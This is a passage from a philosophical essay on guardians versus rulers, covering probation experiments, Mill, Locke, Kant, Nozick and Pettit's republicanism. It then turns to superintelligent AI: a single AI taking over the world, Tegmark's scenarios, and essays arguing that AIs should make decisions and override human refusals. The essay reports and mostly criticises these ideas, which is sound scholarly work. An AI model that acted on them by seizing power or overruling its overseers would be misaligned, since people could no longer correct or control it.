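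| Share of probationers who | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| Violated a condition | 89% | 82% |
| Missed a visit to their probation officer | 30% | 44% |
| Failed to pay fees and fines | 11% | 18% |
| Had a new arrest | 40% | 44% |
| Had their probation revoked | 25% | 22% |
| Had a new conviction | 28% | 26% |

The difference in arrests could be due to chance. With about 750 people in each group, the true reduction could be up to about nine points, but it is very unlikely to be close to Hawaii's 26. HOPE probationers also went to jail more often and for more days in total, and their supervision cost more. The National Institute of Justice reported that revocations were significantly higher in the Arkansas and Oregon counties, and the Arkansas group also had more new convictions. CrimeSolutions, a US government website that rates crime programmes, classes the replicated version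 of HOPE as ineffective.

Poor execution probably doesn't explain the failure. The counties generally followed the model well, although they struggled to hold hearings within three days. Alm later said that HOPE depends on good rehabilitation work, with sanctions to support it. Lattimore and colleagues replied that the government had not described the programme to the counties that way, and that all four had added HOPE to existing services. A separate trial of a similar programme in Delaware also found no reduction in drug use or crime.

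A longer follow-up in Hawaii, which Lattimore and colleagues summarise, suggests a better explanation. By then, 42% of HOPE probationers had faced a new charge, compared with 47% of the others, a gap much like the one in the four counties. The difference that lasted in Hawaii was in revocations, at 13% for HOPE and 27% for the others. Two of the four counties revoked probation for only about a tenth of ordinary probationers, so HOPE had few prison terms to prevent there.

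The table also suggests that HOPE deterred the acts it was likely to punish. It made punishment nearly certain for missing an appointment, and people missed fewer appointments. When researchers gave drug tests to a small sample from both groups, HOPE probationers had fewer positive results, so the higher number of recorded violations is probably due to HOPE testing people more than five times as often. But HOPE did nothing to increase a burglar's chance of being caught. Its supporters hoped that people who stopped taking drugs would also commit fewer crimes, and this mostly did not happen.

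The failure also has a more encouraging reading. *Outcome Findings From the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (2016), an earlier article on the same trial, reports that arrests did not rise under HOPE either. A court can apparently respond to violations quickly and avoid long sentences without making the public less safe.

### Certain penalties and severe ones

A penalty of three days in jail for every violation and a penalty of 60 days for one violation in 20 both average three days in jail per violation. Kleiman accepts that rare, delayed and severe punishment would work on perfectly rational people. But many offenders are impulsive, and a punishment that probably won't come hardly affects them. Their experience under the 60-day system also misleads them, whereas the three-day system shows them after their first violation that they will be punished. Someone who breaks the rule 13 times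 under the 60-day system has a better than even chance of never going to jail, and each time he gets away with it he has more reason to think that he always will.

Severity can also make a penalty less certain. A judge who must choose between 60 days and nothing has good reason to choose nothing when the case is doubtful or the violation minor, and a kind judge will do so more often than a harsh one. Doubling a penalty strengthens the threat only if the judge remains more than half as likely to impose it as before. A benevolent authority that relies on one severe sanction, like a regulator whose only power is to close a television station, is therefore likely to make threats that nobody believes.

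Mild, certain penalties suit a reluctant authority better than severe ones, as long as they leave the offender worse off than if he had not offended. They also do less damage when the authority is wrong, and HOPE guarded against such mistakes by running a second test for anyone who denied taking drugs. But mild penalties still need something severe behind them. Even a few days in jail takes force to impose on someone who doesn't turn up, and HOPE needed police and federal marshals to find such people. The most severe penalty belongs at the top of the pyramid, for people who defy everything below it. Some harms are so grave that the authority can't let anyone commit them even once, and for these neither the pyramid nor a few days in jail afterwards is enough.

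Penalties that follow every violation are harder to reconcile with the high threshold in step 5. HOPE jailed people for missing appointments, and in the four counties this meant more time in jail overall. An authority that enforced a long rulebook this way would use force constantly. Kleiman argues that nobody can enforce everything, so an authority should choose a few things that it will never tolerate, say exactly what they are, and respond every time. On this view, the high threshold should apply when the authority decides what to forbid. An authority that forbids very little can respond to every violation and still seldom use force. If it forbids a great deal and overlooks most of the violations it sees, people can't tell which threats it means, and it will have to punish some people to make that clear.

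## A guardian instead of a supreme ruler

A guardian forbids only serious harm, so it can enforce all its rules and still rarely use force. A wise and kind supreme ruler could do much more good, perhaps without hurting anybody, and it isn't obvious why such a ruler should hold back.

### The good despot

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill rejected as a "radical and most pernicious misconception" the long-standing British saying that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. A good despot would need accurate reports from every branch of government in every district, and would have only the same 24 hours a day as a labourer to deal with them. Mill set this difficulty aside, supposed that one man of "superhuman mental activity" could manage everything well, and asked what would happen to everyone else.

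Mill thought that few people bother to think about a question unless their thinking might make a practical difference. When a despot settles all public questions, their thinking makes no difference, so most people stop informing themselves about those questions. They also stop caring about their country, because they have nothing to do for it, and turn to comfort and amusement. Within a few generations the country declines or a stronger neighbour conquers it. Mill considered a good despot worse than a bad one in this respect, at least in an advanced country, because a good one saps people's energy more. In his view, the mild rule of Augustus left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against Tiberius.

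Rome is weak evidence, because the Romans had also been through decades of civil war, which might have made anyone prefer quiet to politics. But the mechanism is easy to recognise in a shared flat. When one tenant pays every bill and calls every plumber, the others soon don't know what the rent is. They may use the free time to write novels, though, and Mill admitted that private business would preserve some of people's intelligence. His argument is strongest when applied to the ability to govern, which people would need as soon as the good despot died.

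The despot in this argument could do all this damage without using force, because he harms people by making their decisions for them. An authority that follows step 5 of the restraint argument can therefore still be a bad ruler if it leaves people nothing to decide.

Mill went on to consider a despot who keeps the power to tax, legislate and govern but holds it "in reserve". He allows a free press, lets towns run their own affairs and perhaps consults an elected council. Mill thought this would remove many of the evils of despotism but would not last. People who can discuss politics will form opinions, and sooner or later most of them will oppose something the despot wants. He becomes a constitutional king if he defers to them and an ordinary despot again if he silences them. If he does neither, he and the people will quarrel until he gives in or someone replaces him. In the meantime, people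 would know that he could take back their liberty at any moment, so they would hold it only "on sufferance".

A guardian faces less of this problem, because most people want somebody to stop murderers and will seldom object when the guardian does. But Mill's prediction that the despot must lose depends on the despot needing soldiers and taxpayers, and a ruler who needed neither could ignore public opinion forever.

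Mill made an exception for temporary dictators, such as Solon in ancient Athens, who use all their power to remove obstacles to freedom. *The Self-Extinguishing Despot* (Chiu and Taylor) explains that he also thought an enlightened despot could prepare a people for democracy by cultivating the virtues it requires. Such a despot makes himself unnecessary, since Mill expected any real education to make people want control of their own actions. The weakness is that the despot decides when his people are ready, and he can always find a reason to delay.

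### Precedents and rivals

Locke was kinder to good rulers. His *Second Treatise of Government* defends prerogative, a ruler's power to act for the public good where the law is silent, and sometimes against the law. For example, it may be right to pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. Locke observed that the English had given their wisest and best princes the most freedom to use this power, because everyone could see that they meant well. Later rulers claimed the same freedom as a right of their office and used it for their own benefit. He thought this explained a saying that the reigns of good princes had always been "most dangerous to the liberties of their people".

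Suppose that each new ruler has a 10% chance of being a bad one. If a good prince acquires a power that passes to his successors, there is about a 52% chance that at least one of the next seven rulers will be bad. An authority's estimate of C, the harm that force does, should therefore include what its successors may do with the precedent. A machine that lasted forever would have no successors, but somebody else might take control of it.

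Locke thought it reasonable for people to leave a ruler's prerogative unlimited while he used it for the public good, and to define it by law once a ruler abused it. If the ruler and the people disagreed about whether he had abused it, there was "no judge on earth" between them, and the people could only "appeal to heaven", by which Locke meant resistance. Both this remedy and Mill's prediction about the despot depend on the people having some chance of winning.

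Kant relied more on competition between states. He thought that constant war would push states towards a common constitution, but he warned that putting them all under a single head could lead to "the most fearful despotism". As a government's territory grows, he argued, its laws lose their force, and a "soulless despotism" finally collapses into anarchy. Scholars disagree about what he feared. In *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, Fang (2024) responds to Pauline Kleingeld's view that Kant objected only to creating a world state by violence. Fang argues that Kant believed most states had begun in violence, and that whether a state is despotic depends on how it governs now.

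On Fang's reading, competition and public debate help keep an ordinary ruler in check. He faces foreign rivals and may have to fight them, so he has to leave people enough freedom for trade and industry to develop. Public affairs are also close enough to his subjects' lives that they care and argue about them. A world ruler would have no rivals, and most of his business would be remote from any particular citizen's life. In *Perpetual Peace*, Kant hoped for a peace based on a balance between vigorously competing powers, unlike the peace that despotism brings on "the graveyard of freedom".

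Kant's federation has no head, so nobody can compel its members to keep their agreements, which is the problem Hobbes described. But a guardian strong enough to keep the whole world safe would escape the checks these writers relied on. Locke and Mill assumed people could resist their ruler, and Kant assumed a ruler has rivals.

Believers have long thought of God as a guardian of this kind. In *Process and Reality*, Alfred North Whitehead (1929), a mathematician who became a philosopher, complained that Christians had instead modelled God on an emperor who makes the world obey his will. The Church, he wrote, gave God "the attributes which belonged exclusively to Caesar". He preferred an idea he found in Christianity's origins in Galilee, of tender things that work slowly and quietly by love. In the chapter *God and the World*, he calls God "the poet of the world", who leads it patiently by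 a vision of truth, beauty and goodness and does not fight destructive force with destructive force.

Whitehead's history does not refute the God he disliked, because an idea that came from emperors can still be true. His own God is not a guardian either. This God can only persuade, so he has no force to be reluctant to use, and people could not rely on him to stop a murder. But Whitehead is right that a supremely good being need not give orders.

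### A framework for many communities

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) described an authority that has the power to use force but few occasions to use it. He thought people differ too much for any one community to suit them all. The best society would therefore be a framework in which people could found, join and leave communities of many kinds. A central authority would stop communities from invading one another or trapping their members.

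The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that a community can be much stricter than the framework as long as its members consent. One might hold all property in common, and another might centre public life on a particular form of worship. Nozick thought that perhaps no community would choose to be as laissez-faire as the framework. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* quotes a later book in which he says that a society should coercively demand only "the ethics of respect", a set of rights against interference.

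The framework answers Mill's objection well because the members of each community have to run it themselves. Keeping the central authority's job small is harder. Suppose a man joins a commune at 20, hands over his savings and wants to leave at 50. If the commune keeps the money, he is free to go but has nothing to live on, and the authority has to decide whether that amounts to trapping him. A girl born in the commune may never have heard that other communities exist, or her teachers may have told her that everyone outside is damned. If the authority ignores this, her right to leave is worth little. But if it insists that every child learn about the alternatives, it is directing how the commune brings up its children, which some communities would not survive.

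Even this minimal guardian must therefore make some judgements about how people should live. Nozick also set aside the problem of controlling a central authority strong enough to do its job, because he had nothing to add to what others had written about federations and checks and balances.

### Help that steers

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog Overcoming Bias what would happen if a single AI improved itself so fast that it could take over the world. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined that a beneficial superintelligence would set up a world with better rules, then fade into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and finally vanish once people no longer needed it. He offered this picture only as one person's guess at what the whole human species would want after reflection, and he thought programmers should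 have the machine work that out rather than build his guess into it.

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky explained why he wanted the AI to fade away. He thought help from a much stronger agent could leave people's own choices with no effect on what happens to them. People could also come to depend on the help and stop trying, like some heirs to large trust funds. This second concern extends Mill's worry about despots to private life.

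To illustrate the first danger, he imagined an AI whose goal is for you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. You seem to have earned almost all the money yourself, but if you had been going to earn less, the AI would have predicted that and given you more. A second AI gives you $1,000,000 no matter how much you would earn.

| You earn | First AI gives you | You finish with | Second AI gives you | You finish with |
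|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

With the first AI, earning anything up to a million dollars leaves you with the same total, as if your earnings were taxed at 100%. The second AI gives you 4,000 times as much as the $250, yet it steers you less, because every dollar you earn adds to your total.

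One might object that the first AI hands over its $250 and leaves, so if you stopped working you would have only $250. Yudkowsky replies that the AI based its gift on a prediction of what you would decide, so if you had been going to stop working, it would have given you the million. The strength of this reply depends on how accurate the AI's predictions are.

He also admitted that his view has an odd consequence. If the second AI had chosen its gift because it wanted you to finish with exactly $1,999,750, you would receive the same money, but the AI would be steering you as tightly as the first one. It seems strange that how tightly it steers you should depend on how it reached its decision. A commenter on *Free to Optimize* suggested asking only what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less hard, which seems right. The same kind of question distinguishes a reluctant police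 officer from an unarmed bystander, who behave alike when there is no trouble.

By this test, how much an authority rules depends on how far people's choices determine the results, and the amount of force or help it uses is a poor guide to that. A guardian does take some results out of people's control. If it reliably stops murders, a man can no longer decide whether his neighbour lives. It would even resemble the first AI if it topped up everyone's income to $10,000, because someone who earned $6,000 would end up with no more than someone who earned nothing. But anyone who could earn well above $10,000 would still gain by working. The first AI steers people so much because it sets its minimum at $1 million.

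Yudkowsky's own solution was a world with improved rules that are stable and simple enough for people to plan their lives around. People know that gravity has no exceptions, so they don't pray to it to spare their aeroplanes, as they would to a god who made exceptions.

Another commenter noticed a weakness in the comparison with gravity. The improvements people want concern things like accidents and murders, which have no simple physical definition. Gravity acts on a surgeon's knife and a murderer's in the same way. A rule that stopped only the murderer would need a judge to tell them apart. If the judge is much cleverer than the people it judges, they may find its decisions hard to predict, and they would lose the stability that Yudkowsky wanted.

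### Three scenarios from *Life 3.0*

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark imagines a range of futures with superintelligent AI. Three of them bear on the difference between a guardian and a ruler.

Tegmark's benevolent dictator runs the world openly and enforces strict rules, and most people are glad of it. Yet its world resembles Nozick's framework. It has sectors for different tastes, such as learning, religion and pleasure, and people can move freely between them. A few rules apply everywhere, and each sector adds its own. The AI is still a supreme ruler, because people can choose between the lives on offer but have little say in how their society develops. Tegmark expects some of them to miss having that say.

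The gatekeeper interferes only as much as it must to stop anyone from building another superintelligence. Judged by how little it forbids, it is nearly a pure guardian. But if ending ageing or travelling to other stars takes a superintelligence, the gatekeeper has ruled them out for everyone for ever, however many people want them. A single ban can therefore direct how everybody lives. The ban might still be justified if a second superintelligence would probably be a rogue actor.

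The protector god looks after people only in ways that preserve their feeling of being in control, and it hides so well that many of them doubt it exists. It does badly on Yudkowsky's test, even though it sounds the gentlest of the three, because it protects the feeling of control rather than control itself. In *Free to Optimize*, he insisted that people want to steer their own lives, not merely believe that they do. A hidden guardian also loses the benefits in step 2 of the restraint argument. Power that nobody knows about cannot deter or reassure anyone, so the protector god has to act every time people need protection.

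### An act of war

Before any of these machines could show restraint, someone would have to give it enough power to control everybody. Hanson objected to that step in the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*. He argued that the AI's values would still be the ones Yudkowsky wanted it to have, however abstract the process that produced them. Many people would not be grateful, he said, and would see the attempt as "an act of war against them".

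Yudkowsky replied that someone who volunteers to divide a pie fairly is morally better than someone who seizes all of it, even though both are doing what they want. He said Hanson might as well call George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy. Another commenter pointed out that Washington had led one violent revolt and crushed another, in which farmers resisted paying towards the national debt.

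The pie example is a defense of Yudkowsky's motives, but the other people at the table may still ask who gave him the knife, and they can't tell in advance that he will cut fairly. A government that discovered the project would see a rival about to gain absolute power, and would have only the rival's promise to use it gently. Even a peaceful government would then have a reason to attack first, out of what Hobbes called diffidence. According to one comment in the exchange, if the AI took two years to become all-powerful and other people noticed after one, they would have a year to destroy it.

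This objection applies to guardians as well as rulers, because both must start with the same power. The founders could reduce the danger by seeking other people's agreement first, as Schwitzgebel's multilateral AI would, but they would then have to accept that some people might refuse.

### Arguments for handing over power

Some recent writers think people should accept a much more powerful ruler. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an essay posted online in 2026, considers what would happen if one person controlled an obedient artificial superintelligence (ASI). Its author thinks rulers have mostly behaved badly because they were afraid of rivals, short of resources or badly informed. For example, a regional party chief assured the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that production was crippled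 in later years.

A ruler with an unbeatable and honest AI would have no rivals to fear and no need to exploit anyone. He could be generous while giving up almost nothing, and most people have at least some goodwill towards others. The essay therefore suggests that "secure power probably purifies", and puts the chance of a good or very good result at 90–99%.

The author compares rule by one person with a world in which many people own AIs that can invent weapons and build better AIs. Whoever attacked first might win, and preventing a first strike might require watching everybody closely, which would concentrate power anyway. The author considers one-person rule only the least bad option and would prefer to slow or pause AI development.

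A commenter was not persuaded by the excuses for past rulers, arguing that someone who hurts other people for a small profit is bad in the ordinary way, and might hurt them for fun if he no longer needed the profit. The author replied that most powerful people have more empathy than sadism, which is probably true. But nobody has ever held secure and absolute power, so the essay's figure of 90–99% is a guess, as the author more or less admits. If there is a 5% chance that the ruler turns out to be a monster, the gamble is better than a future that is neither good nor bad only if a monster's rule would be less than 19 times as bad as a good ruler's would be good. A sadist who controlled everyone for ever could easily be worse than that.

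The essay also predicts that after long reflection most rulers would leave people free and well off while keeping a large share of resources for their own projects. Its hope is therefore that a supreme ruler will choose to become a guardian. Even if he did, his subjects would be in the same position as the subjects of Mill's despot who holds his power in reserve.

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, would let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. The pseudonymous blogger expects AIs to become more virtuous and intelligent than people, and able to decide faster when technology is changing quickly. The blogger thinks people should hand over power only after strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, have stable preferences, are good at philosophy and have made good decisions when less was at stake. The blogger compares the handover to representative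 democracy, in which voters hand power to politicians.

But voters can dismiss politicians, and they might find it much harder to dismiss AIs that controlled the legal system. Bentham's Bulldog also wants the AIs to follow moral arguments to conclusions that people would reject. The AIs might conclude, for instance, that the best future contains a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. The blogger expects that people would refuse to create that world even if they learned that they ought to, and sees such refusals as a reason not to leave people in charge. AIs that overruled people on how to live because the people were wrong would be supreme rulers.

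Bentham's Bulldog suggests a compromise in which people would keep the resources near Earth and the AIs would use distant parts of space to create as much value as possible. That would be closer to guardianship, at least near Earth. But the blogger also wants AIs to change their values when they encounter a better argument, and such an argument might one day persuade them to abandon the compromise.

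Ordinary political safeguards may not help much against a ruler of this kind. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Citizens must be able to follow their government's reasons, notice when it oversteps and judge its record. Rost tests an imaginary superintelligent authority with limited powers against six requirements, such as accountability, and finds that it fails four. He thinks better institutions could fix two of these failures by limiting the authority's scope and making the system more resilient. He sees no such remedy for the other two, people's inability to understand the authority's reasons and their inability to control it.

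Rost also cites David Estlund, who uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone has a right to give orders because she knows more. A patient can take his doctor's advice without owing her obedience. But Rost thinks an expert guardian would face constant pressure to become a boss. If the guardian can do everything better than any human institution, every problem that people handle badly becomes an argument for letting the guardian handle it instead.

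The AI company Anthropic is more cautious than Bentham's Bulldog in its published constitution for its Claude models. It asks Claude to use power with restraint and to cooperate with people who oversee or revoke that power, and it advises extreme caution about giving AIs high-stakes power that nobody could take back.

### Whether someone who sets permanent rules is still a ruler

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky denied that his vanishing superintelligence would be a god that rules over people. By that standard, he said, aging and death would also count as a god, and a malevolent one. But nobody decided that people should age, whereas someone would have decided on the new rules and could have chosen differently.

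The builder's departure also doesn't help much. Someone who wrote a constitution that nobody could ever amend would govern people born centuries after her death, and would do so more firmly than a living queen, because the queen might change her mind.

Whoever sets permanent rules is therefore a ruler in the matters those rules cover. How much she rules depends on how much of people's lives the rules determine, and the case of the gatekeeper shows that a single rule can determine a great deal. A permanent ban on murder leaves almost every way of life open, but a permanent limit on technology, or on how many children people may have, rules out many.

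An authority's fallibility is a reason to make few rules permanent. If it has a 90% chance of being right about each of ten separate rules, the chance that it is right about all ten is only about 35%. If people can change the rules, they may find and correct the mistakes. But a ban on invading one's neighbours protects nobody if the people who want to invade can vote to repeal it.

One compromise is that people write the rules and the guardian only enforces them. Amendments could require very broad agreement, including from those whom a rule protects. The guardian could then stop an invasion at once, and people could still lift a ban on some technology if they came to regret it. This would also meet Kant's demand that whoever makes the laws should not carry them out. The weakness is that, as Locke observed, no judge on earth can settle a dispute between a people and its ruler. If the guardian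 refused an amendment, nobody could overrule it, and what Locke called an "appeal to heaven", a resort to force, would fail against an authority that nobody could resist.

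## Whether unused power already makes people unfree

Republican political theorists think uncontrolled power makes people unfree even when nobody uses it. They would object to a guardian that nobody could resist, even if it accepted every amendment and went for centuries without using force. Their tradition goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American political party.

### Domination without interference

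The philosopher Philip Pettit has done the most to develop this view. In *Republicanism* (1997), he gave three conditions for one person to dominate another.

1. He has the capacity to interfere with her.
2. He can do so on an arbitrary basis.
3. The interference would affect certain choices that she is in a position to make.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, says that one person can interfere with another by removing one of her options, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving her about it, or credibly threatening any of these. The interference is arbitrary if it depends only on the interferer's decision and nothing forces him to consider her interests as she sees them. In later work Pettit prefers to call such interference "uncontrolled", meaning that she has no control over it. The choices that matter most are what Pettit calls the basic liberties, such as speaking freely,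 moving house and making contracts.

The usual example is a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes. The slave still acts only with his master's permission. Pettit compares him to a horse ridden with slack reins, which picks the path until the rider wants to go somewhere else. In a modern case, a woman can say what she thinks at election time only because her employer, who could fire her for her political opinions, chooses to let his staff speak freely.

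People can also interfere without dominating. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, repeats Pettit's example of a man who wants to drink less, so he gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise to wait at least 24 hours before returning it when he asks. When she makes him wait, she restricts his choice on his own instructions. She would dominate him if she kept the key because she had decided for herself that he drank too much. For the same reason, Pettit thinks a state can tax and punish its citizens without dominating them if they control how it does so. People may therefore be unfree under a guardian that has never touched anyone, even though they may be free under a police force that makes arrests every day.

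According to Pettit, a powerful person's moral principles don't make the people under his power free, because he could abandon those principles. People are free only if something outside him stops him from interfering with them, or something inside him makes him unable to, as a phobia would.

Pettit thinks people need only enough protection to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on the other's power to interfere. He calls this the "eyeball test". Because the test concerns reasons rather than feelings, a timid man's fear of a neighbour who has no power over him does not make him dominated, and someone can be dominated without ever finding out. However, the dominating party must know about its power. By this standard, Tegmark's hidden protector god dominates even the people who doubt that it exists.

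### The gentle giant

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the liberal view that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with them, reply that freedom depends on how probable interference is. They can agree that the kind master's slave is unfree, because masters can change their minds or sell their slaves. If he has a 5% chance each year of ending up with a cruel master, the chance that this happens within 20 years is 64%. Carter and Kramer also look at combinations of actions. A slave who has to flatter his master to avoid a beating can speak his mind or stay unhurt, but not both. He is less free than someone who can do both, even if his flattery always prevents the beating.

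Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, criticise Christian List and Laura Valentini's theory of freedom, which is related to Pettit's. They argue that if the mere possibility of a constraint made people unfree, unfreedom would be everywhere.

Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could easily subdue a whole village but wants only to live alone, gathering food and meditating. The giant will leave the villagers in peace whatever they do, so none of them needs to flatter him. Kramer accepts that the giant dominates the village but denies that he makes anyone in it less free.

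Pettit's theory implies that the giant does make the villagers less free. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, write that someone with an unhindered ability to interfere dominates others even if his benevolence makes him unlikely to use it. The villagers live as they please only because the giant lets them. For Pettit, the possibility that somebody will acquire power over you gives you reason to worry in proportion to how likely that is, but if somebody already has that power, you have a further reason to object, however unlikely he is to use it.

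Pettit also argues that if freedom depended only on how likely interference is, people could make themselves free by flattering the powerful. This is a good objection to a crude version of the liberal view, but Carter and Kramer already count the need to flatter as a loss of freedom. The objection doesn't apply to the giant, because nobody has to flatter him.

The villagers can do everything they could have done if the giant had never been born, so it seems forced to say that he has taken away their freedom. They could still reasonably prefer not to depend on him. Kramer can stipulate that the giant will never change, but the villagers can judge him only by his record. If there were a one-in-500 chance each year of his turning violent, someone who lived near him for 80 years would have about a 15% chance of seeing it happen. As long as people can't be sure of an authority's character, liberals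 and republicans both have reason to want some control over it. If someone could prove that the authority would never abuse its power, only the liberals would be satisfied.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the real complaint in such cases is about inferiority. As Pettit describes Kolodny's view, a person is subordinate to someone more powerful if the powerful person uses that power over her or welcomes having it, or if she submits to it. A reluctant authority could refrain from using its power and dislike having it. But submission includes feeling grateful that the power goes unused, so the authority's restraint might encourage people to submit. Kolodny also holds that only individual human beings can rank above or below one another, which seems to imply that neither a state nor a machine can make anyone its inferior. That is hard to accept as a complete account, because people who depended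 on a machine's goodwill would surely have something to complain about.

### Whether the people dominate one another

In Pettit's solution, the state protects individuals from one another, and the people protect individuals from the state by being ready to resist it through votes, protests and, in the end, revolution. Simpson argues that this can't work. If the people are strong enough to overthrow the state, they are also strong enough to overpower any one citizen, and nobody could stop them. If they are too weak to overthrow it, the state dominates everyone.

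He supports this with a story about three masters and a slave who is strong enough to resist any one of them but not two. Suppose one master wants to force him to do something and the other two refuse to help. The slave depends on the goodwill of those two, because he could not resist if either of them joined in. Now suppose all three are kind. The slave is safer, since two masters would have to turn against him, but he would still be wise to stay on good terms with them. If one master's kindness does not make a slave free, it is hard to see why the kindness of three should.

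A more realistic example is a young Dalit, a member of a group that higher castes treated as untouchable, drawing water from a village well. Higher castes once lynched Dalits for this. He carries a knife and could fight off one attacker but not several. Suppose his neighbours now sincerely believe in his equal dignity, and only that belief stops them from attacking him. By Pettit's own rule about moral principles, their sincerity does not make him free.

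People may have joint power over someone even if they have made no plan to attack him. Simpson points out that strangers on a beach may be able to save a drowning swimmer by linking arms in a chain. It would be odd to deny this just because they have not yet linked arms. Pettit also needs unorganised people to have joint powers, because the citizens who are supposed to keep a government in check have not yet organised a revolution.

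Lovett and Pettit reply that only some unorganised groups have joint powers. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could overpower her if they attacked together. But even if two of them wanted to, they could not do it until each knew what the other wanted and both knew of a plan, such as a place to wait. Asking around would be risky, because most people would be horrified. So these two might acquire power over her, but they do not have it yet. By contrast, the white customers in a café in the American South of the early twentieth century dominated a black customer, even if nobody said a word, if they all knew that they would back anyone who ordered him to leave.

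Lovett and Pettit say the same distinction explains how the people can check a government without dominating individuals. In a healthy democracy, citizens know that others will support them if they resist a government that breaks the constitution, but someone who tried to raise a mob against a random neighbour could expect condemnation.

This is convincing about the jogger but less reassuring for someone unpopular, like Estlund's Ms Powers, whose neighbours all knew what the others thought of her and could agree to shun her without meeting. Even a random person is safe from a mob largely because most people would refuse to join it or would oppose it. The outside check on each would-be attacker is therefore other people's decency. Simpson's positive conclusion, that freedom depends on citizens' willingness to restrain themselves and stand up for one another, seems right even if Lovett and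 Pettit have shown that republican freedom is possible.

Lovett and Pettit also concede that the slave may have good reason to fear three kind masters who have made no plan, because they could easily make one. They attribute his fear to the probability that the masters will team up, which is the kind of reason Carter and Kramer think matters. *Domination and enforcement*, which takes up Simpson's challenge, suggests that the freest world might be a stateless one, if people could get there. It treats the need for justified enforcement as unfortunate, but does not recommend abolishing the state.

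### Sparrow's argument about friendly AI

In 1970, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, said that once computers got control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it and, with luck, might become their pets. Many researchers have since tried to find ways to make a superintelligent AI friendly. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) uses Pettit's theory to argue that friendliness would not be enough.

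1. People have strong reason to want to be free.
2. People are not free if another agent can interfere arbitrarily in their choices, whatever that agent's motives are.
3. A superintelligent AI could interfere in people's choices, and they could not stop it.
4. Making the AI friendly would affect what it wants to do to people, but not what it could do to them.
5. So even a friendly superintelligence would make people unfree, and they have strong reason not to build one.

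Premise 1 is modest, since Sparrow allows that people might sometimes be right to give up their freedom for other benefits, though he thinks these would have to be spectacular. Premise 2 is Pettit's theory, so anyone who agrees with Kramer about the giant will reject it.

Sparrow defends premise 4 against several proposals. An AI that interfered only for people's good would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. Sparrow says it would not be enough for the AI to ask people what they want and carry out their decisions, because power has to be "hostage to reason". A government must justify itself in terms that citizens accept and must lose its power if it fails to convince them. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, whereas an AI that nobody could overthrow would listen to people only because it chose to. A guarantee that the AI will never want to harm anyone would not help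 either, because the AI would still be able to harm people if it wanted to.

Sparrow thinks people would remain free only if the AI *could not* act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence, or that a machine with the limit would count as a genuine agent. Locking in its motives would also lock in any mistakes in its idea of people's interests.

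Sparrow adds that people could never pass the eyeball test with a superintelligence because they would not be its equals. This misapplies the test, because Pettit wants people to be equally secure against interference, not equally clever. A student, for example, can look a brilliant teacher in the eye. Lovett and Pettit also say the test shows only whether someone has enough protection from an agent already known to have power over her. Sparrow therefore has to show separately that the machine would have that power.

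The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Sparrow takes it mostly from writers on superintelligence, and he says he struggles to form an opinion about whether such machines are coming. An AI might be far cleverer than people but still need them to run its power stations, in which case they could stop it. If premise 3 is true, though, his argument applies even to a guardian that only enforces rules people have written, because it would be choosing to follow them.

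The conclusion also depends on what would happen without a friendly superintelligence. People would still live under governments and employers, some of which dominate them, and someone else might build a less friendly machine. So premises 1 to 4 give people a reason not to build a friendly superintelligence, but they do not show that people would be freer without it.

### Luck's reply

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replaces the AI in this argument with God. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing, perfectly free and therefore perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow God or meet God as an equal. On Sparrow's premises, God's goodness would no more make people free than an AI's friendliness would. The premises therefore seem to imply that people should hope God does not exist. Luck thinks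 that anyone who would like God to exist, believer or not, has to reject one of them.

A republican could accept the conclusion, since a person can consistently wish to have no master, even a perfect one. God may also differ from the AI. If God is good by nature, God can't act wrongly, and an agent that can't act against people's interests meets Sparrow's condition for leaving them free. Luck points out that an agent can have limits of this kind, since most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and are still agents. But people would still have no control over God's decisions about what was good for them, so God would not meet Pettit's standard.

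Luck himself rejects premise 1. He asks us to imagine a friendly superintelligence whose technology lets people live in ever greater luxury. They become so corrupt and fearful that they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten them. In one version, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or enslaves all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against human interests and stops the attack. The second future is better, although the AI in it dominates humanity.

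Luck concludes that people should want to be "optimally free" rather than as free as possible. An optimally free person is as free as she can be while an agent exists that could interfere with her but would do so only when that was right. Such an agent would not stop a parent from scolding a child a little too harshly, but would stop him from burning the child with a cigarette. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some uncontrolled power over their children, because removing it would also remove the intimacy and care that children need. Gheaus wants parents to dominate their children as little as good care allows.

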